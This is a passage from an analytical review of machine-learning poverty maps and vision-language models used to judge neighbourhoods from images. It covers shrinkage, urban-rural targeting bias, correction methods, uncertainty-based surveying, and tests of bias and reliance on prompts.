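Aiken and colleagues also trained a model to recognise whether a place was urban, then checked how well its output ranked places by wealth. The table compares this model's rank correlation with wealth to that of the model trained on wealth.

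| Country | Trained on wealth | Trained on urban status |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In Honduras, recognising cities predicts wealth nearly as well as the wealth model does, because cities there are much richer than villages. Two combinations of the 4,000 features account for at least 90 percent of their variation, and in many countries these two separate urban from rural places.

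The explanation fits India and the United States poorly, because urban status predicts little about wealth in either country. Wealth models for these countries must use something else, and part of it may be location, since random splits put places from every part of the country into the training data.

The map's R² would be lower within cities or within the countryside than across both together, even if the model's errors were the same size everywhere. Suppose the gap between urban and rural places accounts for half of all the variation in wealth, and the map has an overall R² of 0.70, so its errors equal 0.30 of the total variation. Only 0.50 of the variation remains within each group, so R² there is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40. The lower figure is the one that applies to a programme confined to cities.

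Satellite models also explain less of the variation between places when a programme covers only poor ones. The Center for Global Development pointed out that in an early satellite study of African countries, R² fell to about 0.1 when the researchers included only places near the global poverty line.

### Why predictions bunch towards the average

Shrinkage, the bunching of predictions towards the average, follows from the way regression works. Let y be a place's true wealth, ŷ its predicted wealth and e the error, y − ŷ. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. It leaves no correlation between the errors and the predictions, because if high predictions tended to be too high, lowering them would reduce the total. The variation in true wealth therefore splits into two parts:

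V(y) = V(ŷ) + V(e)

R² is the share that the predictions account for, which is V(ŷ)/V(y). Now take the slope of a line that gives the average prediction for each level of true wealth. Writing C for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together,

slope = C(ŷ, y)/V(y) = C(ŷ, ŷ + e)/V(y) = V(ŷ)/V(y) = R²

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) gives the same result. If R² is 0.6, a place 2 standard deviations above or below average gets a prediction about 1.2 standard deviations from average in the same direction. The shrinkage factor equals R² exactly only for a plain least-squares fit judged on the population it was fitted to. Ridge regression usually shrinks predictions further because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

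The model predicts an average wealth of −1.2 for places whose true wealth is −2, so it overestimates the wealth of places that an aid agency cares about. This is not an avoidable mistake, because true wealth averages −1.2 across all the places with a prediction of −1.2.

Shrinkage makes poverty look rarer than it is. If wealth follows a normal distribution and the poverty line is 1 standard deviation below average, 15.9 percent of places are poor. The predictions have a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, so the line is 1.29 of their standard deviations below average, and about 9.8 percent of predictions fall below it. Based on the joint distribution of actual and predicted wealth, these would include about 43 percent of the truly poor places, so a programme that paid every place predicted to be below the line would miss more than half of the places it was meant for.

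### What changes the order

A government with a fixed budget may ignore the poverty line and help the places with the lowest predictions. Uniform shrinkage then does no harm, because multiplying every place's distance from the average by 0.6 keeps the places in the same order. In the example above, choosing the 15.9 percent of places with the lowest predictions would find about 59 percent of the poor ones instead of 43 percent.

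It still misses 41 percent, because predictions also vary among places with the same true value. Places with a true value of −1 get −0.6 on average, but one may get −1.1 and another −0.1. This variation changes how places are ranked, and it affects cities and the countryside differently. In Honduras, 99.7 percent of the places in the poorest fifth are rural, so almost any error that swaps a rural place with an urban one moves aid from a village to a city.

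To test how much scatter alone could explain, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the surveyed wealth figures, enough to match the satellite model's squared error, and ranked places by the result. In most countries, rural places ranked as richer than they were, usually by more than they did with the satellite predictions. In the Philippines and the United States, however, rural places ranked as too poor with the satellite predictions but not with random noise, so something about the images must be responsible.

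Errors tied to a place's appearance can reverse the wealth ranking of two places. Suppose villages average 40 on a wealth index and city neighbourhoods average 60, and the images show only whether a place is a village or a city neighbourhood. The model then predicts 40 for a village whose true score is 38, and 60 for a city settlement whose true score is 35. Aid allocated by predicted wealth would go to the village, even though the settlement is poorer.

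### Simulated aid programmes

To measure how these errors would affect aid, Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that helps the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth. They compared these places with the fifth that was poorest in the surveys. Precision and sensitivity are equal in this setup, because each wrongly chosen place replaces one that should have been chosen.

Nationwide, precision was between 54 and 71 percent, depending on the country. It was 46 to 65 percent for programmes that targeted only the poorest fifth of urban places, and 38 to 73 percent for those that targeted only the poorest fifth of rural places. Choosing places at random would give 20 percent.

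The next table shows how much of the aid would go to rural places in the nationwide programme.

| Country | Rural share using surveys (%) | Rural share using the map (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4 | 92.4 | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9 | 84.7 | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7 | 96.3 | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1 | 90.7 | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2 | 88.5 | −1.7 |
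| Indonesia | 97.8 | 96.5 | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0 | 52.1 | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3 | 93.6 | +3.3 |

Rural places receive too little aid in eight countries and too much in two. A small difference in a group's share of the aid can be a large loss if the group is small. The Peruvian countryside loses about a twentieth of its aid, while urban places in the Philippines lose a third, receiving 6.4 percent of the total instead of the 9.7 percent they should get.

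An allocation can include the right share of rural places and still select the wrong ones. In Honduras, at least 29 percent of the selected places were mistakes, but only 3.7 percent of all selected places were urban. Nearly all the mistakes therefore gave one village aid that should have gone to another, and comparing urban and rural shares cannot detect such mistakes. The simulation also ignores population, so a hamlet counts as much as a large city neighbourhood.

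Aiken and colleagues seem to contradict themselves on Nigeria. They list it with the Philippines and the United States as a country where the map ranks rural places as poorer than they are, which should bring those places extra aid. They also list it among the countries where rural places get too little aid. The second claim is correct, since the rural share in their table falls from 93.1 to 90.7 percent.

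A map can rank rural places as too poor on average and still cause some of them to miss out on aid, because the average includes every rural place, while aid depends only on which places fall below the cut-off. For example, the true order of six places, from poorest to richest, might be village A, village B, settlement A, settlement B, settlement C and village C, while the map orders them as village A, settlement A, village B, village C, settlement B and settlement C. The map ranks village B one place too rich and village C two places too poor, so on average it ranks villages as too poor. But if only two places can receive aid, settlement A gets the aid that should have gone to village B.

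Whether a precision of 54 to 71 percent is good enough depends on the alternative. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia compared maps with true poverty rates. Maps made only from public geographic data did poorly and were no better at targeting than traditional poverty maps, which need more data. Machine learning could rival the traditional maps in other setups, so the weakness seems to come largely from the data. But a country whose last census is very old may have no good traditional map.

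### How maps miss the urban poor

Aiken and colleagues attribute the pattern in the Philippines and the United States to the weak link between living in a city and being wealthy in those countries. If a country has many poor city neighbourhoods, a model that treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth will fail to identify them as poor.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The link between wealth and urban status is slightly weaker in Mexico than in the Philippines (a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.53) and much weaker in India, yet rural places received too little aid in both Mexico and India. The researchers also checked whether, across the 100 splits, rural places gained more aid when predicted wealth tracked predicted urban status more closely. The correlation was 0.47 in the United States but only 0.19 in the Philippines, and between −0.11 and 0.12 everywhere else.

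Satellite images can be misleading. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) notes that dense, compact building usually accompanies development but is also found in informal settlements. Bright lights at night may come from an industrial zone where few people live. The paper's method adjusts for those lights and performed better than earlier models in Cape Town, Dhaka and Phnom Penh.

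Scale is another problem because the Demographic and Health Surveys, to protect privacy, shift the published location of each urban cluster by up to 2 km. Aiken and colleagues therefore had to average the image features over a circle of that radius, which covers more than 12 square kilometres. A settlement a few hundred metres across would hardly affect the average, even if the original image showed every tin roof.

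*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, describes very detailed images that reveal pockets of extreme poverty inside wealthier neighbourhoods. In Hyderabad, a method that measures the gaps between buildings identified slums with 83 percent accuracy, and in Mumbai a method that combines texture, colour and vegetation reached 90 percent. These methods recognise only one kind of poor area, so they would miss poor families in ordinary apartment blocks.

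Sometimes the training labels leave out the urban poor. Algama and colleagues labelled an area of Sri Lanka as poor if it fell below a fixed point on an index of housing and household assets. Of 13,985 areas, 1,925 fell below it, and all of them were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. Its rank correlation was 0.756 among rural areas and 0.516 among urban ones, although the narrower range of urban scores may explain some of the difference.

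An asset index can also understate poverty in cities, where a family may own a television but struggle to pay for food. Algama and colleagues compared their index with official estimates of how many people could not afford basic consumption, and only 17 districts ranked among the 25 poorest on both measures. Even a map that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore miss eight of the 25 poorest districts in the official estimates.

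They also looked at areas that differ sharply from their eight nearest neighbours, such as a poor enclave in a rich district. Prediction errors in the most distinctive third of areas were 10.8 percent larger than in the least distinctive third. This is weak evidence that maps miss poor enclaves, because the measure doesn't distinguish them from rich ones and its overall correlation with error was only 0.079.

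### Two corrections by group

Aiken and colleagues tried two ways to restore the balance between urban and rural areas. One adjusts the predictions so that each group's average matches its average in the training data. Suppose rural places average −0.50 in the training data but their predictions average −0.30, while urban places average 0.75 but their predictions average 0.45. The correction subtracts 0.20 from every rural prediction and adds 0.30 to every urban one.

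The correction changes the prediction for a village from −0.9 to −1.1 and for a city settlement from −1.0 to −0.7, so the village comes first in line for aid. Corrections like this moved aid towards the countryside, which often helped where rural places had been getting too little. They could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico they moved too much aid. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with R² rising by at most 0.02.

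The other correction keeps the predictions unchanged but sets separate cut-offs for rural and urban places. If a programme in the Philippines can help 1,000 places, about 903 should be rural and 97 urban according to the surveys, but the uncorrected map would pick 936 and 64. The correction selects the 903 rural and 97 urban places with the lowest predictions in each group. In the simulations, this brought the rural share close to its correct value in every country, as expected when the training places are a random sample of the same country.

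Group cut-offs are better for dividing aid correctly between the groups because they can correct a bias against either one. They do not improve the ranking within a group. The 33 extra urban places in the Philippines are the next lowest on the urban list, and in the simulations confined to cities, 35 to 54 percent of selections were wrong. The cut-offs will also preserve the old division of aid if poverty has moved to the cities since the survey.

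Both corrections require knowing which places are urban. When Aiken and colleagues predicted urban status from the same satellite images, group cut-offs no longer reduced the bias, and adjusting the averages made no significant difference in most countries.

Urban status predicted from the images adds no new information to them. If the model mistakes a sprawling poor settlement for countryside, or a large village for a town, the predicted status will often repeat the mistake. The correction works by supplying each place's true status. A regression given that status, and free to use it without penalty, would have an average error of zero for both urban and rural places in its training data.

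Many countries have an official list of urban areas, which would solve the problem. For countries without one, Aiken and colleagues suggest testing existing global maps of urban areas. Many of those maps also come from satellite images, so a country would have to check them on the ground.

### Correcting shrinkage

Group corrections address the balance between city and countryside, but the predictions within each group still bunch together. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) tried to undo this in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They subtitled the paper "One Map, Many Trials" because they want one team to publish a wealth map that many others can use to evaluate aid projects.

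Shrinkage of predicted wealth toward the mean makes projects look less effective in evaluations. Models trained on about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries had an R² of about 0.75 and a slope of 0.79. If a project raised a district's wealth by 10 points, a map made with them would show a gain of only about 7.9 points.

The simpler of their two corrections fits a line to places that the model was not trained on but for which surveys exist:

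predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m

It then solves for true wealth, which gives (predicted wealth − m)/k. With a slope of 0.79 and an average of 32, a village predicted at 16 moves to 32 − 16/0.79, or about 12. The second correction, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, adjusts each prediction by an amount that depends on how common predictions of that size are. For district averages, it raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a scale of 100.

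Dividing by the slope is right for estimating the effect of a project but wrong for counting poor places. The table uses the earlier example, where R² is 0.6 and 15.9 percent of places are truly poor, to compare three ways of scaling the predictions around the average.

| Scaling | Average prediction for a place at −2 | Places predicted to be poor (%) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | 9.8 | 0.63 |
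| Divide by √0.6 | −1.55 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| Divide by 0.6 | −2.00 | 21.9 | 0.82 |

Dividing by 0.6 removes the shrinkage but also magnifies the scatter, so too many places fall below the line. Dividing by √0.6 gives the right number of poor places but leaves some shrinkage. Making no correction gives the smallest error for a typical place. No single version of the map is best for all three purposes, which is a problem for a plan to publish one map for everyone. All three versions put the places in the same order, so the choice between them would not change who gets aid from a programme that ranks places.

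Methods that prevent shrinkage during training face the same trade-off. Pettersson and colleagues tested one that penalises the model when its predictions for any fifth of the wealth distribution are too high or too low on average. The slope improved to 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. Lee and Chen force the slope to be exactly 1 when fitting a regression. This must also increase the squared error on the training data, because ordinary least squares already minimises it.

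Better inputs would avoid the trade-off. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows that adding features that reflect the same underlying quantity reduces shrinkage caused by noise in the features. In a simple case where each feature has as much noise as signal, one feature gives a slope of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and ten give 10/(1 + 10), or 0.91. But adding features will not help if none of them reflect how poor a city household is.

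Pettersson and colleagues warn that their corrections remove only shrinkage and that the corrected maps may still be biased. In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas that surveys had not reached, and underestimated it in wealthier, urban ones. Methods that let relationships vary from place to place improved overall accuracy but barely helped where the models had been weakest. Ru and colleagues conclude that those areas need more survey data and better satellite measures.

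### Surveying the uncertain places

If new surveys are necessary, a map can help decide where to hold them. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how uncertain a good map is. Its model for Africa also had an R² of 0.75, near the top of published results. For each neighbourhood, the researchers calculated a range that should contain its true wealth 90 percent of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100. Centred on the average, it would run from about 18 to 47. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators.

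With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates would misclassify 20 percent of poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13 percent of the others as poor. Pettersson and colleagues reduced both error rates to 5 percent by adding a third category, "indeterminate". In outline, they used surveyed neighbourhoods that the model was not trained on to set two thresholds, one that only 5 percent of poor neighbourhoods score above and one that only 5 percent of the others score below. The model could then classify 69 percent of cases as poor or not poor.

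One proposal for aid programmes is to withhold aid from neighbourhoods clearly above the eligibility line, pay those clearly below it, and send surveyors to some or all of the rest. This method was simulated in 17 countries, each time using a model trained without that country's data. For any given share of poor neighbourhoods left out, it delivered more money per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone, paying everyone or using standard prediction ranges.

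The comparison with a full survey unfairly favours the map, because Pettersson and colleagues set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, which would leave no money for aid. With a budget ten times as large, a full survey would take only a tenth of it, and the map's advantage would be much smaller.

The limit on errors also applies only to the average across all poor neighbourhoods. Suppose 90 percent of them are rural and 10 percent urban. A programme that wrongly excluded 2 percent of the rural ones and 32 percent of the urban ones would exclude 5 percent overall (1.8 + 3.2) and so meet a 5 percent limit. In the simulated maps, direct aid went mostly to poorer rural areas, and the method tended to withhold it from dense city centres. But it sent many surveyors to smaller cities and the edges of large ones, which would help to find some of the urban poor. Pettersson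 and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group, which requires survey data from enough poor urban neighbourhoods.

Those surveys also need to be recent. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) found that existing methods become less accurate when researchers apply them to later years. Its model, Tempov, achieved competitive accuracy with 10 percent of the usual survey samples, so a small, frequent survey may be enough to keep a map current. But such a survey would lose most of that saving if it visited too few city neighbourhoods to measure the errors there.

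### Health programmes

Aiken and colleagues name three social assistance programmes and cite evaluations of development policies in Uganda and Rwanda. None of these is a health programme. The Malawian programme paid cash in cities, where satellite maps tend to be less reliable.

If a health agency used a wealth map to allocate aid, the map's errors would add to the errors from using wealth as a proxy for health needs. Suppose half of the places in the poorest fifth of a country have low vaccination coverage, compared with a tenth of all other places. If the agency used a perfect map to send vaccinators to the poorest fifth, 50 percent of the places they visited would have low coverage. If only 60 percent of the places selected were actually in the poorest fifth, that share would fall to 34 percent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10), assuming the map's mistakes are unrelated to vaccination.

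Agencies can map health needs directly instead of using wealth as a proxy. WorldPop's *Development and Health Indicators* describes models that combine household surveys with geographic data to map vaccination coverage, contraceptive use, and maternal and newborn health. These models still use geographic data to fill the gaps between surveyed clusters. An agency would have to test them separately in cities and in the countryside, because a map of vaccination coverage could be accurate for a country as a whole and still miss an unvaccinated settlement in the middle of a city.

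## Vision-language models asked to judge neighbourhoods

The models described so far all learned their task from labelled places. A vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, can be used without that training. A user uploads photographs of a street and asks how poor the area is. A health department without survey data or programmers could do this, but would find it hard to tell where the answer came from.

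A vision-language model judging a neighbourhood from photographs may use visible details, such as cracked paving. It may also recognise the place and draw on what people have written about it. Or it may repeat a general association from its training text, such as one between a city's name and poverty, whatever the photographs show. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 14 percent of adults in Millside have diabetes. If it based the estimate on the look of the streets, the method might also work in the next town. If it recognised Millside and its training data included a news story about diabetes there, the photographs added no information about diabetes beyond what was in the story. If it gives 14 percent for any place whose name it associates with poverty, its estimates will be too high for places where diabetes is less common.

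Bieri, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCity3D*, show how far learned associations can go without local training. They used a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. They then measured how closely aerial views of American homes matched the phrases "expensive property" and "cheap property". If a and b are the two similarities, the score is

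score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so a home that matches both phrases equally scores 0.5. Across seven cities, the correlations between these scores and actual sale prices ranged from 0.28 to 0.67. The network had no sale prices to learn from, only the captions, so its idea of "expensive" is that of the people who wrote them.

### What a photograph adds to existing records

A city considering such a model usually has some data already. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, tested whether photographs improve on that data, using three vision-language models and seven attributes of streets, buildings and neighbourhoods. The table compares the models' answers from images alone with the best alternative that needed no image. For population and house prices, the figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 9.9, so lower is better.

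| Attribute | Images alone | Without images | Source of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage (balanced accuracy, %) | 50.4–54.7 | 72.3 | Labels of nearby road images |
| Curb ramps (% correct) | 52.7–76.0 | 78.0 | City register |
| Building type (% correct) | 72.2–77.3 | 58.8 | Always the most common type |
| Building function (% correct) | 59.0–63.0 | 56.0 | Labels of nearby buildings |
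| Floors, buildings with 1–4 (% within one floor) | 86.0–92.0 | 59.3 | Nearby buildings on the map |
| Floors, buildings with 15 or more (% within one floor) | 3.4–21.5 | 17.4–17.7 | Nearby buildings on the map |
| Population (average error) | 2.03–2.65 | 1.78 | Five nearest areas |
| House price (average error) | 2.08–2.97 | 0.17–0.24 | Five nearest areas |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's sensitivity and the share of undamaged cases it gets right. A model that never reports damage scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50, and the three models did barely better than that. They found only 5 to 24 percent of the damage in the Beijing road images. Road damage is visible in principle, and networks trained on labelled road pictures are the usual tool for finding it, so the result reflects these models' weakness more than missing information in the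 photographs.

The population scores are percentile ranks divided by ten. If they are spread evenly, answering 5 for every area would give an average error of about 2.5, close to the image-only errors of 2.03 to 2.65. The house-price comparison is less informative than its huge margin suggests, because the prices came from whole ZIP codes and 68 percent of the sampled tracts had exactly the same value as at least one of their five nearest neighbours. Copying a neighbour's value was bound to work well, and the test cannot show whether photographs reveal price differences within a ZIP code.

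Tan tested three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash. Much stronger models exist and might well find more of the road damage. But no model can count floors that a photograph cuts off, and some facts are not in the photograph. When asked how far a building was from the nearest hospital, the three models did slightly worse with a photograph (20.4 percent correct) than with coordinates (22.4 percent).

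Photographs were most useful where records were sparse. For counting floors, their advantage over the map was about 5 percentage points when the nearest building with a known floor count was within 100 metres, and more than 30 points when it was over 400 metres away. This supports using photographs to fill gaps in building inventories, but it does not show that they can fill gaps in statistics about the residents.

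Researchers seldom compare predictions from street images with predictions from location or neighbouring labels alone. Tan reviewed 33 studies published since 2020 that predicted features of buildings from street images, and none reported how accurate predictions would be without the images.

### Swapped photographs and false records

Tan tested what the models' answers depended on by replacing the photographs with ones of other places and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Accuracy fell by 59 to 67 percentage points for building type and by 35 to 46 for number of floors. The answers usually shifted towards the building in the new photograph, so the models were using the images to judge these attributes.

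For population, the replacement pictures came from another city, but the prompt still named the original one. The share of answers within one point of the true score fell by 20.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5 Flash and hardly changed for the other two models. Tan infers that those two models relied more on the city's name than on the scene. Another possible explanation for GPT-4o-mini is that it had little accuracy to lose. Its average error with the original pictures and the city's name was 2.76, worse than answering 5 every time.

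The next test put false records in the prompt, written in the style of an official register. When the prompt gave a wrong number of floors, between 87 and 99 percent of the answers were within one floor of that number. A third of the buildings in this test had one to four floors, and the same models could count the floors of such buildings correctly from a photograph about nine times in ten. Two of the models followed the false record most often for tall buildings, where the roofline was usually out of view, but GPT-4o-mini followed it at every height.

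The results for road damage are harder to interpret. The false record described a newly resurfaced road. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the record for almost every image, compared with 42 percent for Qwen3.5 Flash. But GPT-4o-mini hardly ever reported damage even when it was given no record, so the match is weak evidence that the record influenced its answers.

A health department could mistake a model's repetition of an old record for new evidence. Suppose an official uploads this year's photographs of Millside with a note from a 2015 survey that housing conditions are good. If the model repeats the note, the department may think the photographs have confirmed it, even if they show boarded windows. Running the model on the same photographs without the note would reveal the problem.

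### Which places models recognise

Vision-language models can often recognise a city from a photograph. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), tested four models on 1,200 images from 111 cities in 43 countries. The best model correctly named 53.8 percent of cities, and accuracy was substantially higher for economically developed and densely populated places.

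Vision-language models probably perform better in some cities partly because people have written more about them. *CityBench* (2024) found that models located street images well in New York, London and Paris but poorly in Shanghai, Cape Town and Nairobi, which have far fewer Google results and Wikipedia entries. A comparison of six cities cannot establish the cause, and counts of web pages are only a rough proxy for a model's training data.

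Language models' knowledge of places also varies within cities. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked three language models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. The models overlooked some real restaurants and invented others, and the invented ones were concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. The test used only text, but a model that recognises a street in an image would draw on the same uneven knowledge.

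A vision-language model recognises some places better than others, which makes its comparisons between rich and poor places unreliable. Its estimate for a famous district may rest on published statistics, while its estimate for an obscure one has to come from the photograph or a general association. An agency that checked the model only in well-known districts would learn little about its errors elsewhere.

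### Seventeen cities, seventeen models

*CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of social and economic estimates, and it supplied the population and house-price tasks in Tan's study. It covers 17 cities and 11 tasks: economic output, population, house prices, violent crime, public transport use, driving to work, building height, mental health, access to health care, life expectancy, and the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. Ten street photographs and a satellite image normally represent each area.

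When Liu and colleagues asked 17 models for the numbers directly, most of the R² values were low or negative. A negative R² means the model's errors were larger than if it had given the average for every area. Many answers bunched around the citywide average. Asking for a score from 0 to 9.9 instead of an exact figure did not help much.

The models did better in another test, which had them describe each photograph by scoring 13 visible features, such as façades, trees and sidewalks. A regression trained on local data then turned the scores into estimates. Average R² across the 11 tasks was between 0.14 and 0.34, depending on the model. The highest R² was 0.59 for building height, but only 0.25 for mental health and 0.11 for violent crime. Like the earlier studies, this method requires training on local data, but it uses a vision-language model instead of a ResNet-50.

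Fine-tuning the models on CityLens data raised R² for mental health to as much as 0.42. But the mental health labels are PLACES estimates, so, as with obesity, a model can predict them by learning who lives where.

Liu and colleagues also compared how well the scored features could be used to estimate economic output in different cities. R² was 0.399 for six cities in the "Global North", including New York and Tokyo, and 0.168 for seven in the "Global South", including Mumbai and Nairobi. After adjusting for scale, the typical error was only about 10 percent larger in the second group.

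Scores also varied widely within the groups. In the lower-scoring group, Shanghai and São Paulo had R² values above 0.43, while Mumbai and Moscow had values near or below zero. Liu and colleagues note that Moscow's place in the group is debatable. They suggest that rich and poor people live closer together in Mumbai and Moscow, or that the street images are worse. The labels may also contribute, because they come from a worldwide grid of estimated output that could be less accurate where local statistics are scarce.

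The comparison shows that accuracy differs between cities, but not whether the estimates for poor cities are too low or too high. It also doesn't show how the models perform in poor districts within a city. Liu and colleagues say that nobody should use CityLens to inform real decisions about health or public resources.

### Lower accuracy in poorer homes

The clearest evidence that errors vary with household income comes from photographs taken inside homes. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, about 1,200 photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms from Dollar Street and asked it what kind of room each one showed. The families lived in 54 countries and had monthly incomes between $27 and $14,753. The table groups the results by the country's Human Development Index, which combines income,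 education and life expectancy.

| Country's development | Correct (%) | Vague answer (%) | Potentially offensive answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 37 | 3 |
| Medium | 56 | 34 | 2 |
| High | 79 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Very high | 91 | 5 | 0 |

Family income strongly predicted accuracy, and the country's level of development was no longer significant once income was taken into account. Vague answers, such as "room" or "dwelling", were also more common for poorer families. These answers could reflect uncertainty or a safeguard against insulting descriptions.

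The gap was much smaller in photographs people took to advertise their homes on Airbnb. Across 12 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy varied only from 79 to 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Within the United States, it rose from 80 percent in lower-income counties to 91 percent in higher-income ones. The published confidence interval for the American result does not contain its own estimate, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. A county's average income is also a poor indicator of who owns a particular advertised house.

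GPT-4V is now several generations old, but newer work on image models, including *STAMP*, still finds an income gap on Dollar Street. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with text. CLIP's scores generally rose with income when the text only named the object, but the gap almost disappeared when the text also described what the object was for.

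This suggests that part of the problem is the wording. A pot over an open fire may not look much like a "stove", but it matches "something to cook on". For streets, asking whether a shop sells fresh food, instead of whether it is a supermarket, might help identify the ethnic grocers that Xie says the standard measure may miss. The study covers only household objects, so a separate test would be needed to see whether this narrows the gap for neighbourhoods.

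Some results for neighbourhoods are more encouraging. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (Howell, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to estimate poverty and tree cover from street images, then used those estimates to study the effects of 1930s redlining. The effects it found were statistically indistinguishable from those based on authoritative data. This is good evidence that the estimates can be used to compare large groups of neighbourhoods. But errors in individual neighbourhoods can cancel out in such a comparison, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough for a health programme that has to choose individual neighbourhoods.

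### Harsher judgement of poorer places

Harsher judgement means that a model rates a place lower than the evidence supports because the place is poor or is in a poor country. A model can also be inaccurate about poor places without judging them harshly, for example by mistaking a poor family's kitchen for a workshop.

The offensive labels in the Dollar Street study are some evidence of this. Greene and colleagues counted labels such as "slum", "ruin" and "jail cell". Six older image networks included at least one such label in their top five guesses for 27 percent of the photographs, and did so more often for poorer families. But those networks had to choose from a fixed list. If a network fails to recognise a bathroom with bare concrete walls, "jail cell" may be the closest remaining option, so low accuracy explains some of the offensive labels. GPT-4V could answer in any words, and its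 rate was 3 percent or less in every group of countries.

Greene and colleagues also measured how closely CLIP matched each photograph with 20 positive words, such as "laughter", and 20 negative ones, such as "grief". Pictures from richer families matched the positive words better. Family income and national development together explained about 16 percent of the variation in this score. A photograph of an empty kitchen cannot show grief, so the association must come from the pictures and captions CLIP was trained on. However, the score measures association inside a network, not what a vision-language model would output when asked about a neighbourhood.

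A better test is to keep the same photograph and change the city's name, because any change in the rating must then come from the name. Tan describes a 2026 study by Kim, Li and colleagues that did this with a data set covering more than 200 cities. When the prompt also included a street's location, the models rated streets in African cities as less wealthy and less beautiful, and gave higher ratings to streets in Asian and North American cities.

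Cities differ in average income, so a city's name is evidence about wealth, and using it could make an estimate more accurate. The lower beauty ratings are much closer to prejudice, because a street does not become less beautiful when someone learns where it is.

The effect on health resources would depend on whether streets are compared within a city or between cities. If a city's name lowers the score of every street in it by one point, the streets keep their order within the city but rank lower against streets elsewhere. An agency that gave money to the poorest-looking places would then give more to that city, while an investor looking for attractive districts would avoid it.

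Naming the city does not always favour richer countries. *UrbanFeel* (2025) ran a similar experiment and found only slightly higher average ratings for cities in the Global North. GPT-4o's ratings of wealth dropped when the prompt said that the street was in Paris or Milan, sometimes below those for Cape Town. The paper suggests that an ordinary street falls short of the expectations raised by a glamorous city's name. But LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 gave more positive ratings with most city names. Because the name can raise or lower a rating, an agency cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points for poorer countries.

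Leaving out the name does not make a model's opinion neutral either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, asked three frontier models to describe and score street scenes, with and without instructions to take the viewpoint of a particular region. Without those instructions, the models' answers were closer to the ones they gave from a European or North American viewpoint than to the ones they gave from other viewpoints. The instructions could move the answers closer to descriptions by people in a region, but the models' answers varied less than the people's.

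Whether a model's rating is harsh also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues found that people's ratings of streets vary with their demographics and personality. They also found that models trained on existing sets of ratings tend to score streets higher than people do on positive qualities and lower on negative ones, which makes the models more lenient overall. In *Do Vision–Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), Mushkani compared seven models with 12 people from Montreal community groups on 100 images, half of them synthetic. The models agreed with the participants more about visible features than about impressions.

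The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for harsher judgement, and most of the evidence for both comes from comparisons between homes or countries. To test for harshness within a city, researchers could ask residents of rich and poor districts to rate photographs of both, and have the model rate the same photographs. If the model's ratings fell further below the residents' in poor districts than in rich ones, it would be judging the poor districts more harshly than residents do.

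### When model-written labels become data

Vision-language models can label millions of photographs cheaply, and other researchers may then treat the labels as measurements. The descriptions in OpenFACADES, a public data set of buildings, illustrate this risk. A commercial model wrote them after receiving a street photograph and the floor count from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain.

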